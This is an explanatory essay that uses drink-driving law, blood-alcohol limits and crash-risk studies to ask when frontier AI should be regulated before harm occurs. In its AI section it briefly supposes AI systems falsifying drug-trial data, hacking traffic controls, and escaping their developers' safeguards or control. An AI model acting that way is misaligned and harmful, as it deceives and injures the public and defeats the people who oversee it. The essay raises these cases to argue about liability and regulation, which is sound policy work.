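# Drunk driving and AI risk: when to regulate a dangerous condition and not only the harm it causes

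## What does it mean to regulate a risk factor instead of a harm?

Drink-driving law makes it a crime to drive with more than a set amount of alcohol in the body, whether or not the driver hurts anyone. Alcohol in a driver is a risk factor, meaning a condition that raises the probability of harm without being harm itself. Drink-driving is therefore an endangerment offence, an offence of creating a risk, unlike murder, which is a harm offence because it requires a death. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently compared companies that build dangerous systems to drunk drivers, and they have drawn different conclusions from the comparison.

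### Two drivers

Suppose two people leave the same party in England, each with a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) of 0.12, or 0.12 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. The legal limit there is 0.08, which the Sentencing Council's *Drink driving* lists as 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres. On the way home, neither driver is paying attention, and each drives through a red light. The first crosses an empty junction and gets home. The second hits and kills a pedestrian.

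The first driver has probably committed two offences. Section 5 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive on a public road while over the limit, even if the person drives well and doesn't crash. Running the light is likely to be careless driving too. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance on fatal offences and bad driving gives inadvertently missing a red light as an example of careless driving.

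The second driver has committed both of those offences and a much more serious one, causing death by careless driving when over the limit. A 2022 draft guideline from the Sentencing Council gives the maximum sentence for this last offence as life imprisonment and the minimum driving ban as five years. The two drivers differ only in that the second killed a pedestrian. Philosophers call this problem moral luck.

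Suppose instead that the second driver had a green light and was driving faultlessly when the pedestrian ran out from between parked cars. The driver would still be drunk and the pedestrian would still be dead, but the more serious offence would not apply. The driver would have committed one offence, fewer than the two committed by the driver who ran the light and got home. The Crown Prosecution Service tells its prosecutors that a death does not by itself turn a collision into careless driving, and that drinking is irrelevant to the standard of driving unless the evidence shows that it impaired that driving.

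California gets a similar result in a different way. A drunk driver who gets home safely has usually committed a misdemeanour, according to UC Davis' *Driving Under the Influence (DUI)*. If the driver kills someone, Public.Law's text of *Penal Code section 191.5* requires that the driver also did something else that caused the death. The lesser of the section's two offences requires ordinary negligence, and the more serious one requires gross negligence. The drunk driving itself does not count as that other act, according to the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 590. Gross Vehicular Manslaughter While Intoxicated* (2025). Drunk driving combined with a traffic violation is not automatically gross negligence either, and the jury has to consider how drunk the driver was and how the driver drove.

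### Condition, activity and harm

Drunk driving involves a condition (alcohol in the blood), an activity (driving) and a possible harm (a crash). The condition and the activity are each lawful on their own, so anyone may sit at home with a BAC of 0.12. The over-limit offence is combining the two, whether or not a crash follows.

This means that the law has to decide where the activity begins, which is difficult. Section 5 covers people who are only "in charge" of a vehicle, such as someone in a parked car with the key. They have a defence if they can prove that there was no likelihood of their driving while still over the limit. Attempting to drive is also an offence, but the attempt must go beyond preparation. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance on drink and drug driving describes *Mason v DPP* (2009), in which a robber threatened a man with a knife as the man opened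 his car door, then drove off in the car. When the victim went to the police station to report the robbery, he smelt of drink, and an officer arrested him for attempting to drive while over the limit. He later gave a breath reading of nearly twice the limit. The court held that opening a car door is only preparation, so he had not attempted to drive, even though he was over the limit.

### What the rules require

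Lawmakers who want to reduce road deaths can regulate at several points, from drinking to the crash itself. The table lists the main options.

| Rule | What the case turns on | What makes no difference to guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Punish the crash | Bad driving, a death or injury, and a causal link between them | Whether the driver had been drinking, for the basic offences |
| Punish visibly dangerous driving | Driving far below the standard of a competent and careful driver, where the danger would be obvious to such a driver | Whether anyone was hurt |
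| Punish proven impairment | Whether drink had made this driver unfit to drive | Whether anyone was hurt, and whether the BAC passed a set figure |
| Punish a measured BAC | Whether the person drove, and the BAC at that time | Whether anyone was hurt, how well the person drove, and how well the person holds drink |
| Require a licence in advance | Whether the person drove without one | Everything above |

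To convict a driver of causing a death in England, a prosecutor must prove that the death would not have happened without the driving, that the driving was more than a trivial cause, and that the link was not too remote. Dangerous driving is an offence even without a victim, and prosecutors' guidance is to judge a mistake by its nature rather than its consequences. But someone still has to see the driving or reconstruct it. A drunk driver who weaves home along an empty road has committed this offence but will probably never be prosecuted.

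A rule against impairment regulates the driver's condition rather than how they drive. California's first statute, in 1913, barred any "intoxicated person" from driving, and the courts later asked whether alcohol had appreciably reduced the driver's ability to handle a vehicle as a prudent, sober person would. According to the Supreme Court of California's *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), the legislature added a presumption in 1969 that a driver with a BAC of 0.10 or more was under the influence unless the evidence suggested otherwise. This helped prosecutors, but a defendant at any BAC could still avoid conviction by raising a doubt about being drunk, so in 1981 the legislature created a separate offence of driving with a BAC of 0.10 or more. The limit is now 0.08, according to Public.Law's text of *Vehicle Code section 23152*, which also keeps the older offence of driving under the influence.

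The 1981 offence uses a per se limit, meaning that crossing a measured line is itself the offence. The California court explained this by quoting its counterpart in Washington State: "The statute does not presume, it defines." Under a presumption, the BAC would be evidence of impairment, and a defendant could try to rebut it with a witness who swears that the driver walked straight and spoke clearly. That testimony is irrelevant when the statute defines the offence by the BAC, because the only question is whether the driver crossed the limit. The BAC is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of a danger that is hard to measure directly.

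Police arrested Richard Burg, the defendant, at 2:25 in the morning, and a test 50 minutes later put his BAC at 0.23. He argued that the law gave no fair warning, because nobody can feel the difference between a legal 0.09 and an illegal 0.10. The court thought this was probably true but upheld the law. It took Burg's real complaint to be that the statute was too exact, and it considered exactness a virtue because it left the police no discretion about whom the law covered.

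Under a per se limit, the burden of proof shifts to measurement, because the prosecution must still prove the driver's BAC at the time of driving. The test always comes later, so California lets a court presume that a driver who tests over the limit within three hours of driving was over it while driving, though the driver may rebut this. England uses the lower of two breath readings, and prosecutors there do not bring an over-limit charge on a breath reading below 40 micrograms, although the limit is 35. It is also an offence to refuse a specimen without a reasonable excuse, and the limit would be of little use without that rule.

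England has used the same design for drugs. The Crown Prosecution Service describes driving over the drug limit as a strict liability offence for which prosecutors need not prove impairment. Strict liability means responsibility without proof of intention or negligence, which is different from acting before harm occurs. A strict liability law may apply only after damage has occurred, and a law that punishes a risk before any damage may still require proof of fault.

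A licence requirement applies earliest of all. Someone who drives without a licence is guilty even if they drive well, though only of driving without a licence. When England made it a further offence to cause death while driving unlicensed or uninsured, the UK Supreme Court held in *Hughes* (2013) that some fault in the driving had to contribute to the death; having the car on the road was not enough. The authorities can also take a licence away. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, reports that in November 2026 California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways after a series of traffic violations, without having to show that the cars had injured anybody.

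### How the comparison reaches AI

Of the rules in the table, only the one that punishes the crash applies only after damage occurs. Lawyers call this kind of rule ex post, or liability after harm, and it includes both criminal punishment and compensation. The other rules are ex ante regulation, or regulation before harm, which includes duties, tests, licences and bans that apply whether or not damage occurs.

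In AI, the argument is mostly about the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A dangerous capability is something a system can do that would enable serious harm if somebody misused it or nobody controlled it, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. In a loose analogy with drunk driving, the capability is like alcohol, and training, testing or releasing the model is like driving. The analogy is loose because the ability to find software flaws also helps people who want to repair them, while alcohol doesn't help anyone drive.

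In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (September 2026), the economist Dean Baker compares Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, to a drunk driver. Driving while intoxicated greatly increases the probability of an accident, Baker writes, and "That is why we throw people in jail for it." He would hold AI companies to the same rule.

This is an accurate account of drink-driving law, and it describes both drivers. Yet the remedies Baker stresses apply only to the second. Baker wants companies to be fully liable for any harm they cause, and their chiefs to know that they may go to prison. In all the examples, the damage is already done: an AI system hacks a city's traffic controls and cars crash, or falsifies trial data so that a dangerous drug wins approval, or wrecks a bank's records beyond repair. In one sentence, however, Baker warns of criminal penalties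 for companies that push ahead with testing without appropriate safeguards. This could mean an endangerment offence, complete at the moment of the test, or it could equally mean penalties if the test goes wrong. Baker's *On the Money* (2026), a revised version from two days later, omits that sentence. It adds that drunk drivers also lose their licences, but does not propose licensing AI developers.

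In the one real incident Baker describes, a mistaken AI report led the US Navy to send helicopters to board a Chinese cargo ship that it wrongly believed was carrying parts for Iran's nuclear programme. The Navy checked the information and called the helicopters back in time, which Baker attributes to luck. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, much like the case of the driver who ran the light and got home. If the law applied only after damage occurred, there would be nothing to prosecute.

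So the analogy can support two policies. Baker's reason for jailing drunk drivers supports making it an offence to, say, test a dangerous model without safeguards, whatever the outcome. Baker's remedies support prison and damages for executives whose systems have hurt people. One may want both, and Baker does call sensible regulation desirable. Baker prefers liability out of distrust for the federal officials who would do the regulating, and in the hope that state prosecutors and private plaintiffs would act where those officials would not. That may be a good reason for choosing who enforces the law, but it doesn't settle when the law should step in, since a state prosecutor could enforce an endangerment offence just as well. Baker also expects the threat of prison to make executives careful before anything happens, but legislatures added a blood-alcohol limit even though drunk drivers who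 killed someone already faced that threat.

Other writers have used driving analogies to argue for acting earlier. *Without effective regulation of AI, society is facing a head-on collision* (2026) describes AI as a vehicle accelerating without brakes, seatbelts or speed limits. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts with a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a lifting bridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse before knowing whether the jump would succeed.

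Many places have a general offence of recklessly endangering life. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, written by a non-lawyer, asks whether this offence already covers developers whose systems might escape control and kill people, and answers "yes and no". The offence would cover firing a gun towards a crowd or building a bridge from poor materials. But American courts seem reluctant to speculate about what might kill, and seem to prefer to stop people from repeating what has killed before. If so, a general endangerment offence is weakest against new dangers. Drink-driving law avoids this problem by naming the dangerous condition in advance, so courts don't have to decide in each case whether driving drunk is dangerous.

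Some proposals fall between the two policies. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers strict liability offences for developers whose AI agents create systemic risks to society, by analogy with manufacturers whose chemicals get into waterways. Liability would arise when an agent escapes its developer's safeguards, which is later than a test without safeguards but earlier than an injury.

Liability after harm is limited by what people can find out afterwards. For a drunk driver, the evidence is usually a blood sample. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their safety measures and testing, which makes it hard to check their claims or assign liability. The court's questions may also be narrow. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that after a crash, a negligence court asks whether the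 driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to everyone else or whether the driver needed so large a car. If the same holds for AI, a court would examine how carefully a company built its model, but not whether the company should have built it.

Many conditions besides alcohol raise the chance of a crash. English prosecutors may treat driving with a leg in plaster, or while knowingly short of sleep, as dangerous driving, but they have to argue each case on its facts. Ordinary motorists face a maximum BAC but no maximum number of hours awake. The question remains what must be true of a condition before the law should act on it alone.

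## How was the drink-driving limit set, and has it saved lives?

Before legislatures could regulate a driver's alcohol level alone, someone had to find a way to measure it and show that the measurement predicted crashes. Both took decades, and in the meantime legislatures simply banned drunk driving.

### From drunkenness to a number

New York passed the first American law against drink-driving in 1910, according to *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems*. The offence was "driving while intoxicated" or "under the influence", and a police officer had to record how the driver had behaved and testify in those vague terms. Britain had made it an offence to be drunk in charge of a vehicle before cars existed. *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving* describes this offence as hard to enforce and of limited relevance to much drink-driving. By 1960 there was clear evidence that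 modest amounts of alcohol make people worse at driving, even though people who have drunk that much are usually far from drunk.

The Swedish chemist Erik Widmark did much of the work that turned drunkenness into a number. He developed a way to measure alcohol in a few drops of blood, and in a 1932 monograph he described how the body absorbs and removes it. In a simplified form, his formula is:

BAC = A / (10 × r × W) − βt

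Here A is the alcohol drunk in grams, W is body weight in kilograms, and t is hours since drinking began. The factor r adjusts for the uneven spread of alcohol through the body, and is about 0.68 for an average man and 0.55 for an average woman. The body clears alcohol at the rate β, about 0.015 an hour. An 80-kilogram man who drinks two pints of 5% beer takes in about 45 grams of alcohol, so his estimated BAC is about 0.08 before his body has cleared any of it and about 0.05 two hours after he starts drinking. A chemist can also work backwards from a sample taken at the police station to estimate a driver's BAC at the wheel. These estimates are rough because both r and β vary from person to person.

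Limits followed quickly. Norway set one in 1936, according to *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits* (Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues, 2018). In 1939 Indiana became the first American state to adopt a figure, according to *CDC Grand Rounds*, but only as a presumption of impairment, like the one California used until 1981. Indiana's figure was 0.15, which the man in the example would reach only by drinking between three and four pints at once. Nebraska was the first state with a per se limit, also at 0.15, according to *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*.

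Blood tests are slow and need trained staff. In 1954 Robert Borkenstein of the Indiana State Police invented the Breathalyzer, a portable machine in which alcohol from the driver's breath changed the colour of a chemical solution. A breath test can estimate blood alcohol because blood and breath contain alcohol in a roughly fixed ratio. England's limits are 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood and 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres of breath, which imply a ratio of about 2,300 to 1.

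Borkenstein then led a study in Grand Rapids, Michigan, published in 1964, that compared the BACs of drivers who had crashed with those of drivers who had not. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Compton and Berning, 2015) credits it as the first to firmly establish the link between BAC and crashes. The risk was higher even at moderate levels and grew rapidly from 0.10. Britain's Road Safety Act 1967 set a limit of 0.08 and allowed the police to demand a roadside breath test from drivers they suspected of drinking. England and Wales have kept that limit since.

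American states lowered their limits more slowly. They began cutting them from 0.15 to 0.10 in the 1960s, and Utah became the first to adopt 0.08 in the early 1980s. In 2000 Congress told the rest to do the same or lose some of their federal highway money, and by 2005 every state had a limit of 0.08.

### Comparing drivers who crashed with drivers who didn't

Researchers mostly use the case-control method to study how drinking affects crash risk, because they can't ask people to drive drunk on public roads. They test drivers who have just crashed (the cases) and similar drivers who have not (the controls), then compare the proportion of each group that had been drinking. If alcohol made no difference, the proportions would be about the same.

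*Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving* (Blomberg, Peck and colleagues, 2005) compared drivers who had crashed with drivers who had not in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida. It covered 2,871 crashes of all severities. For each driver who had crashed, the researchers tested two others who passed the same spot a week later at the same time of day. This matching matters because on a Saturday night there are more drinkers on the road, but it is also dark and people are tired. Anyone who compared Saturday-night crashes with Tuesday-morning traffic would attribute the effects of darkness and tiredness to alcohol.

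The method is weakest when drivers refuse the test or flee. In this study, 91.7% of the available crash drivers gave a breath sample, but the figure drops to 81.3% when those who fled are included. Drunk drivers have more reason to flee, so ignoring the missing drivers would make alcohol look safer than it is. Blomberg and colleagues adjusted for them, and for differences such as age and sex, and found a statistically significant increase in risk from a BAC of 0.04. AAAM's *Blood Alcohol Concentration Limit for Driving* (2009), a policy statement from a road-safety association that wants a limit of 0.05 everywhere, reports that the risk was 38% higher than a sober driver's at 0.05, 63% higher at 0.06 and 109% higher at 0.07.

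Compton and Berning report on a later study with the same design, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ran in Virginia Beach for 20 months. Among the drivers who had crashed, 95 had a BAC of 0.08 or more and 3,185 had no alcohol in their blood, a ratio of 0.030. Among the controls, the numbers were 26 and 6,681, a ratio of 0.0039. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an odds ratio of 7.7. The odds ratio is close to the relative risk because crashes are rare. A driver at or above 0.08 was therefore nearly eight times as likely to crash as a sober one.

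That group includes everyone from drivers just over the cutoff to the very drunk. To separate them, the researchers fitted a curve to the data and adjusted it for age and sex. The table compares some points on the curve with limits governments have chosen.

| BAC | Risk of a crash compared with no alcohol | Where this is or was the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.85 times | Norway, Sweden |
| 0.03 | 1.20 times | Japan |
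| 0.05 | 2.07 times | Scotland, Utah, most of Europe |
| 0.08 | 3.93 times | England and Wales, US states other than Utah |
| 0.10 | 5.64 times | Many US states from the 1960s |
| 0.15 | 12.18 times | Indiana in 1939, Nebraska's first per se limit |

The risk rises gradually, with no jump at any of these points. Between 0.05 and 0.10, each extra 0.01 multiplies it by about 1.2. Richard Burg, the Californian who complained that nobody can feel the difference between 0.09 and 0.10, was right that the difference is small. The risk is 4.7 times a sober driver's at 0.09 and 5.6 times at 0.10. A legislature that picks a limit is deciding how much extra risk to tolerate, and governments looking at much the same evidence have picked very different amounts.

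The curve is smooth partly because the method used to fit it can't produce a sudden jump. Only 18 crash drivers and 23 controls in Virginia Beach had a BAC between 0.05 and 0.08, the range that matters most to the debate over limits, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The estimate that risk doubles at 0.05 therefore relies heavily on data from drivers with higher and lower BACs. It is also well above the 38% increase found in Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale, though Compton and Berning consider the two studies broadly consistent.

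Drivers with a BAC of 0.01 appear to crash about half as often as sober drivers. So little alcohol probably doesn't improve anyone's driving. People who drive after one small drink may be more careful or experienced than average, or the result may be due to chance, since the difference between the groups below 0.05 was not statistically significant. The effect at high BACs is far too large to explain in either of these ways.

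These figures cover all police-recorded crashes, and two-thirds of the crashes in Virginia Beach only damaged property. The effect on fatal crashes is much larger. AAAM cites an estimate that drivers between 0.05 and 0.07 are 4 to 10 times as likely as sober drivers to be in a fatal crash. *Interaction of marijuana and alcohol on fatal motor vehicle crash risk*, which covered American drivers at selected times on Fridays and Saturdays, found an odds ratio of 63 for drivers at 0.08 or more, before adjusting for anything else.

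### Why almost every drunk trip ends safely

A relative risk doesn't show how often drivers crash. According to NHTSA, American police recorded about 6.8 million crashes in 2019, when Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles. That is about one crash for every 480,000 miles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the average driver was in a crash about once every 275,000 miles. The chance of a crash on a ten-mile trip was about 1 in 27,500.

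If a BAC of 0.08 multiplies this risk by four, the chance of a crash on the way home is about 1 in 6,900, and someone who made the trip every Friday night would crash about once in 130 years. At 0.15, with a relative risk of 12, the chance is about 1 in 2,300. These figures are rough because the police don't hear about every crash and some roads are more dangerous than others. But even if the real risk were several times higher, well over 99% of drunk trips would end safely, so most drunk drivers who say they have always got home safely are telling the truth.

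Such a small risk can still do a lot of damage across a whole country. The share of crashes that would not have happened without the condition is:

share = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the proportion of trips on which the driver has the condition, and RR is the relative risk. Suppose p is 2% and RR is 4. If each sober trip carries one unit of risk, then out of 100 trips, the 98 sober ones contribute 98 units and the 2 drunk ones contribute 8, for a total of 106. If everyone had been sober, the total would have been 100, so drinking accounts for 6 of the 106 units, or about 5.7% of crashes.

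Drunk drivers would be in 8 of those 106 crashes (7.5%), but drinking would have caused only 6 of them (5.7%). The other two would have happened anyway, because sober people crash too. Official statistics usually count crashes in which a driver was over the limit, so they overstate how many crashes alcohol causes, although the gap shrinks as the relative risk rises.

In Virginia Beach, only 0.38% of the control drivers were at 0.08 or more. With the odds ratio of 7.7, the formula attributes about 2.5% of crashes to them. If the odds ratio of 63 for fatal crashes applied to the same drivers, they would account for about 19% of fatal crashes. This calculation mixes two studies and ignores other differences between drivers, but it shows how a very small group can account for a large share of fatal crashes. In Great Britain, 16% of road deaths in 2023 were in collisions where a driver was over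 the limit, according to the Department for Transport's *Proposed changes to penalties for motoring offences*.

By the same arithmetic, a drunk trip with four times the crash risk of a sober one adds about 1 in 9,000 to the chance of a crash, so the police would have to prevent about 9,000 such trips to avoid one crash. This calculation doesn't settle whether it is fair to stop drivers who would have got home safely.

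### Why cannabis is harder

The Virginia Beach study also tested for THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. Researchers found it in 7.6% of the drivers who had crashed and 6.1% of the controls, which gives an odds ratio of 1.25. On these figures alone, cannabis appears to raise the risk of a crash by a quarter.

Adjusting for age, sex and ethnicity almost eliminated the increase, reducing the odds ratio to 1.05. Young men crash more than other people, and if they also use more cannabis, THC will be more common among drivers who crash even if it has no effect on crash risk. Adjusting for alcohol as well reduced the odds ratio to 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.22). By contrast, adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result for alcohol, which went from 3.98 to 3.93 at a BAC of 0.08.

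This doesn't prove that driving stoned is safe, as Compton and Berning warn. Only 15 of the 2,682 crashes in the study were fatal, so it could have missed an effect on fatal crashes. *Cannabis Use and Car Crashes* describes a French study of 10,748 drivers in fatal crashes, which compared those who were responsible with those who weren't. Drivers with THC in their blood had 3.3 times the odds of being responsible. The odds rose with the amount of THC, and the effect remained after adjustment for alcohol and other factors. But the researchers attributed only 2.5% of fatal crashes to cannabis, compared with 28.6% to alcohol.

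The bigger problem for a legal limit is that a drug test may not show whether a driver is impaired. Laboratory experiments show that cannabis can impair driving skills, but Compton and Berning describe the relationship between the dose of a drug and impairment as "complex and uncertain in many cases". People respond very differently to the same dose, regular users respond differently from occasional ones, and some drugs remain detectable for days or weeks. A driver may therefore be over a THC limit but unimpaired, or under it but unfit to drive. BAC has some of the same faults, since people differ in how well they tolerate alcohol, but it is a far better measure of the danger.

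England and Wales have had limits for THC and other drugs since 2015. Convictions for driving over a drug limit rose from 4,924 in 2016 to 19,709 in 2024, according to the Department for Transport. Its figures also show that among drivers killed in 2023 who had a toxicology report, 31% had impairing drugs in their bodies and 28% had alcohol. A drug can be present without having caused the crash, so these figures don't show that drugs now kill more people than alcohol does. In Virginia Beach, 14.4% of the control drivers, who had not crashed, tested positive for some drug.

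### Do lower limits prevent crashes?

Even for alcohol, researchers have to look at what happened when governments changed the limit to find out whether a lower one prevents crashes. Evidence that drinking causes crashes isn't enough, because people may not know about the new limit or may ignore it.

Lowering the American limit from 0.10 to 0.08 seems to have saved lives. In AAAM's review of American studies, alcohol-related crashes, deaths or injuries fell by between 5% and 16%. *None for the Road?* (Francesconi and James, 2021) cites two economists' estimates of the fall in fatal crashes overall, 7.2% and 3.1%. On the larger estimate, the change would save about 1,200 lives a year.

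The evidence on lowering the limit from 0.08 to 0.05 is more mixed, and two recent cases point in opposite directions. Utah's legislature voted for 0.05 in March 2017, and the limit took effect at the end of 2018. *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law* (2022), by Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues for NHTSA, compares 2016, the last full year before the vote, with 2019, the first full year under the new limit. Fatal crashes per mile driven fell by 19.8% in Utah and by 5.6% in the rest of the country.

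The new limit is unlikely to have done all of this. Alcohol-impaired driving accounted for about a third of American road deaths in 2011, and Utah is one of the states where people drink least. Even if a third of Utah's fatal crashes had involved alcohol, the limit would have had to prevent more than two-fifths of them to explain the extra fall of 14 percentage points. Utah also has only a few hundred fatal crashes a year, so its rate varies considerably by chance. The American Beverage Institute, a trade group for restaurants that serve alcohol, objected that the law would make criminals of people who had had a drink or two with dinner, when most alcohol-related deaths involve drivers with far higher BACs. Alcohol-related deaths in Utah later rose again, but road deaths rose across the country in 2020 and 2021, so the later rise is also weak evidence of whether the law worked.

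Scotland is a better test because it cut its limit from 0.08 to 0.05 on 5 December 2014 while England and Wales, which have similar drivers and record accidents in the same way, stayed at 0.08 and so served as a control group. Haghpanahan and colleagues compared weekly accident rates from the start of 2013 to the end of 2016. After they adjusted for trends, seasons and the kinds of driver involved, Scotland's rate did not change. The rate in England and Wales fell by 6%, so Scotland's rose by about 7% relative to theirs. Serious and fatal accidents showed no sign of a benefit either, nor did single-vehicle accidents at night, which are more likely to involve drink. Alcohol sales in places such as pubs and restaurants fell by 0.7%.

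This study had no reliable information on which accidents involved alcohol. Francesconi and James had that information, and they compared local areas rather than whole countries, using three statistical methods. They found no effect on drink-drive accidents, accidents at night or at weekends, or accidents among young men.

These results rule out a fall as large as Utah's, but not a small one. For serious and fatal accidents, Haghpanahan and colleagues' comparison with England and Wales is consistent with anything from an 8% fall to a 17% rise. The British government estimates that a lower limit would prevent between 25 and 100 deaths a year, or 2% to 6% of the 1,602 road deaths in 2024. Scotland could have had a benefit of that size without the study detecting it.

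### Who changes their behaviour?

Cutting the limit from 0.08 to 0.05 directly affects only the people who would have driven with a BAC between the two. In Virginia Beach, they were only 0.33% of control drivers. If their relative risk was about three, getting them all to stay sober would have prevented less than 1% of crashes, so any large effect has to come from people who were already breaking the old law.

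Supporters of a lower limit believe that it does change heavy drinkers' behaviour. AAA's *0.05 BAC Per Se* (2026), a briefing from the American motorists' association, estimates that a national 0.05 limit could save 1,302 lives and says that lower limits have reduced fatal crashes at all BAC levels. Some evidence for this comes from South Australia, where the proportion of drivers at 0.15 or more fell after the state adopted a 0.05 limit in 1991. A change in the law brings publicity, and heavy drinkers may take it as a sign that the police have become more serious about drink-driving.

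Haghpanahan and colleagues point out that Scotland lowered its limit without extra enforcement or random breath testing, and that the publicity campaign was not kept up in later years. Francesconi and James also concluded from police numbers and roadside breath tests that enforcement was weak. Penalties stayed the same, and taxis and buses did not get cheaper or easier to find. People who were already driving home after four pints therefore had little reason to stop.

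Other countries mostly fit this explanation. Austria's alcohol-related crashes fell by 9.4% after it adopted 0.05, but it ran intense police and media campaigns at the same time. A comparison of 15 European countries found that those with limits of 0.05 or lower had 7.4% fewer deaths per mile driven, but the difference shrank to 4.3% and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for random breath testing. Queensland fits less well, because its fatal crashes fell by 18% after it adopted 0.05 in 1982, years before it had random testing. One study attributed part of the improvement in the second and third years to increased enforcement, but that doesn't explain the first year, when serious crashes at night fell by 8.2%.

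Early gains can also disappear. The American sociologist H. Laurence Ross studied Britain's 1967 Act in *Law, Science, and Accidents* (1973). Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by about two-thirds at first, but most of the benefit was gone within a few years. Ross thought heavy publicity had made drivers overestimate their chances of being tested, and that they then learned from experience how small those chances were. Something similar happened in the Netherlands, which set a limit of 0.05 in 1974. Before then, roadside surveys had found more than 15% of drivers above that level. The figure dropped to 2% in the first year, then rose to 12% and stayed there for a decade.

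Punishment seems to affect the people who are caught. In *Punishment and Deterrence* (2015), the economist Benjamin Hansen used police test records from Washington State to compare drivers just below and just above the 0.08 limit. The two groups are similar because drivers can't control their blood alcohol that precisely, and they are almost equally dangerous because risk doesn't jump at the limit. But only those above it face the full penalties for drunk driving. They were about 2 percentage points less likely to be caught drink-driving again, a reduction of 17%. Washington has harsher penalties from 0.15, and drivers just over that line reoffended less than those just under it, by a further percentage point.

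These studies suggest that a limit works mainly by making punishment likely, and that its exact level matters less than whether drivers expect to be tested. Britain's record supports this. Drink-drive deaths fell by 88% between 1979 and 2015, and for nearly all of that time the limit was 0.08 throughout Britain. Cars and roads also became safer over that period, so enforcement can't explain the whole fall. But drink-driving's share of road deaths fell too, from 26% in 1979 to 15% in 1989, and has stayed between 12% and 18% since.

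### The limit in England and Wales in late 2026

England and Wales still have the limit of 0.08 that Parliament chose in 1967. Early in 2026 the Department for Transport consulted on lowering it, and on a separate lower limit for novice drivers, without naming a preferred option. Northern Ireland says it plans to lower its limit to 0.05, with 0.02 for novice and professional drivers. In its consultation document, the department acknowledges that Scotland saw no significant reduction in casualties after lowering its limit, and that a lower limit needs stronger enforcement. The department estimates that a lower limit would save 25 to 100 lives a year, based largely on earlier projections. One of those, from a government review, was that it would save 43 to 168 lives in the first year.

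In June a minister was asked about people who drink in the evening and would still be over a lower limit when they drive the next day. The minister gave no estimate of how many there would be and told MPs that the government was still considering the responses (UK Parliament, *Driving under Influence*, 2026). The following month, Salisbury (2026) reported in *Drink-Drive deaths fall to historic low but progress is slowing* that drink-drive deaths and serious injuries were at a record low, and that road-safety experts were calling for tougher laws and stronger enforcement.

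Opponents of a lower limit also want more enforcement. In *Drink-drive limit cut is not the answer to safer roads*, Irving (2026), a publican in Carlisle, near the Scottish border, argues that a cut would hurt rural pubs and that tougher enforcement and penalties would do more for safety. Irving has an obvious interest in the matter, but the Scottish evidence gives some support to the claim about enforcement and penalties.

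The RAC, a British motoring organisation, wants the government to have repeat offenders' cars fitted with alcohol interlocks, which prevent the engine starting if the driver has been drinking. Road Safety GB's *RAC urges Government to introduce alcolocks for repeat drink-drive offenders* reports the RAC's evidence from California, where fitting an interlock within two years of an arrest reduced reoffending by 17% and related crashes by an estimated 26%. An interlock avoids the weak point of a limit, which is its dependence on drivers expecting to meet the police.

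As of 26 November 2026, the government was still preparing its response. On 3 December, the Department for Transport's *Christmas crackdown on drug drivers* (2026) announced money for at least 600 extra roadside drug tests a day through the month. The announcement doesn't mention a new alcohol limit.

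## Is it fair to punish a driver who hurt nobody?

A drink-driving limit can save lives and still be unfair to some of the people it catches. Nearly every drunk trip ends safely, so most people who break the limit hurt nobody, and a few may not have been dangerous at all. Philosophers of criminal law have a fairly good answer to why the law should punish a drunk driver who was lucky enough not to crash, but they still disagree about whether it should punish one whose drinking created no risk.

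### Blame and luck

In *Moral Luck* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement. If pedestrians are there, the driver is to blame for their deaths and will probably be charged with manslaughter. If the pavement is empty, the offence is far less serious and the driver will feel much less guilt. Yet the driver was equally reckless in both cases and had no control over where people were walking.

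Most people believe that nobody deserves blame for things outside their control. If they are right, drunk drivers deserve blame for deciding to drive, and a driver who gets home safely made the same decision as one who kills someone. Anyone who blames the killer for that decision should therefore also blame the driver who hurt nobody. This argument doesn't settle how severe the punishment should be, since a legislature could treat the two drivers equally by jailing both or by fining both.

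Nagel doubts that anyone can apply this principle consistently, because luck affects more than results. A man who meant to drive home drunk but had a flat battery was lucky in his circumstances, and someone with no taste for alcohol was lucky in temperament. If we set aside everything that a person doesn't control, almost nothing remains to judge. People also keep judging by results after accepting the argument against it. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while racing upstairs, that this was awful if the baby has drowned and merely careless if not. The parent can make that judgement before knowing the result, so it isn't just hindsight.

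David Lewis's *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989) gives a reason to treat luck in results differently from luck in temptation. A person who meets a temptation and gives in acts differently from one who never meets it. But suppose Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, and only Dee hits. They wanted the same thing, did the same thing, and put their victims in equal danger. By this reasoning, the man with the flat battery can go free because he never drove, while a drunk driver who met no pedestrians did everything that one who killed somebody did.

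Lewis then asks why the law punishes Dee so much more than Dum. Dee's success may suggest a more determined attempt, but it is poor evidence of determination, and courts usually have better evidence. Even if older criminals tended to be more determined than younger ones, nobody would think it just to give them longer sentences because of their age.

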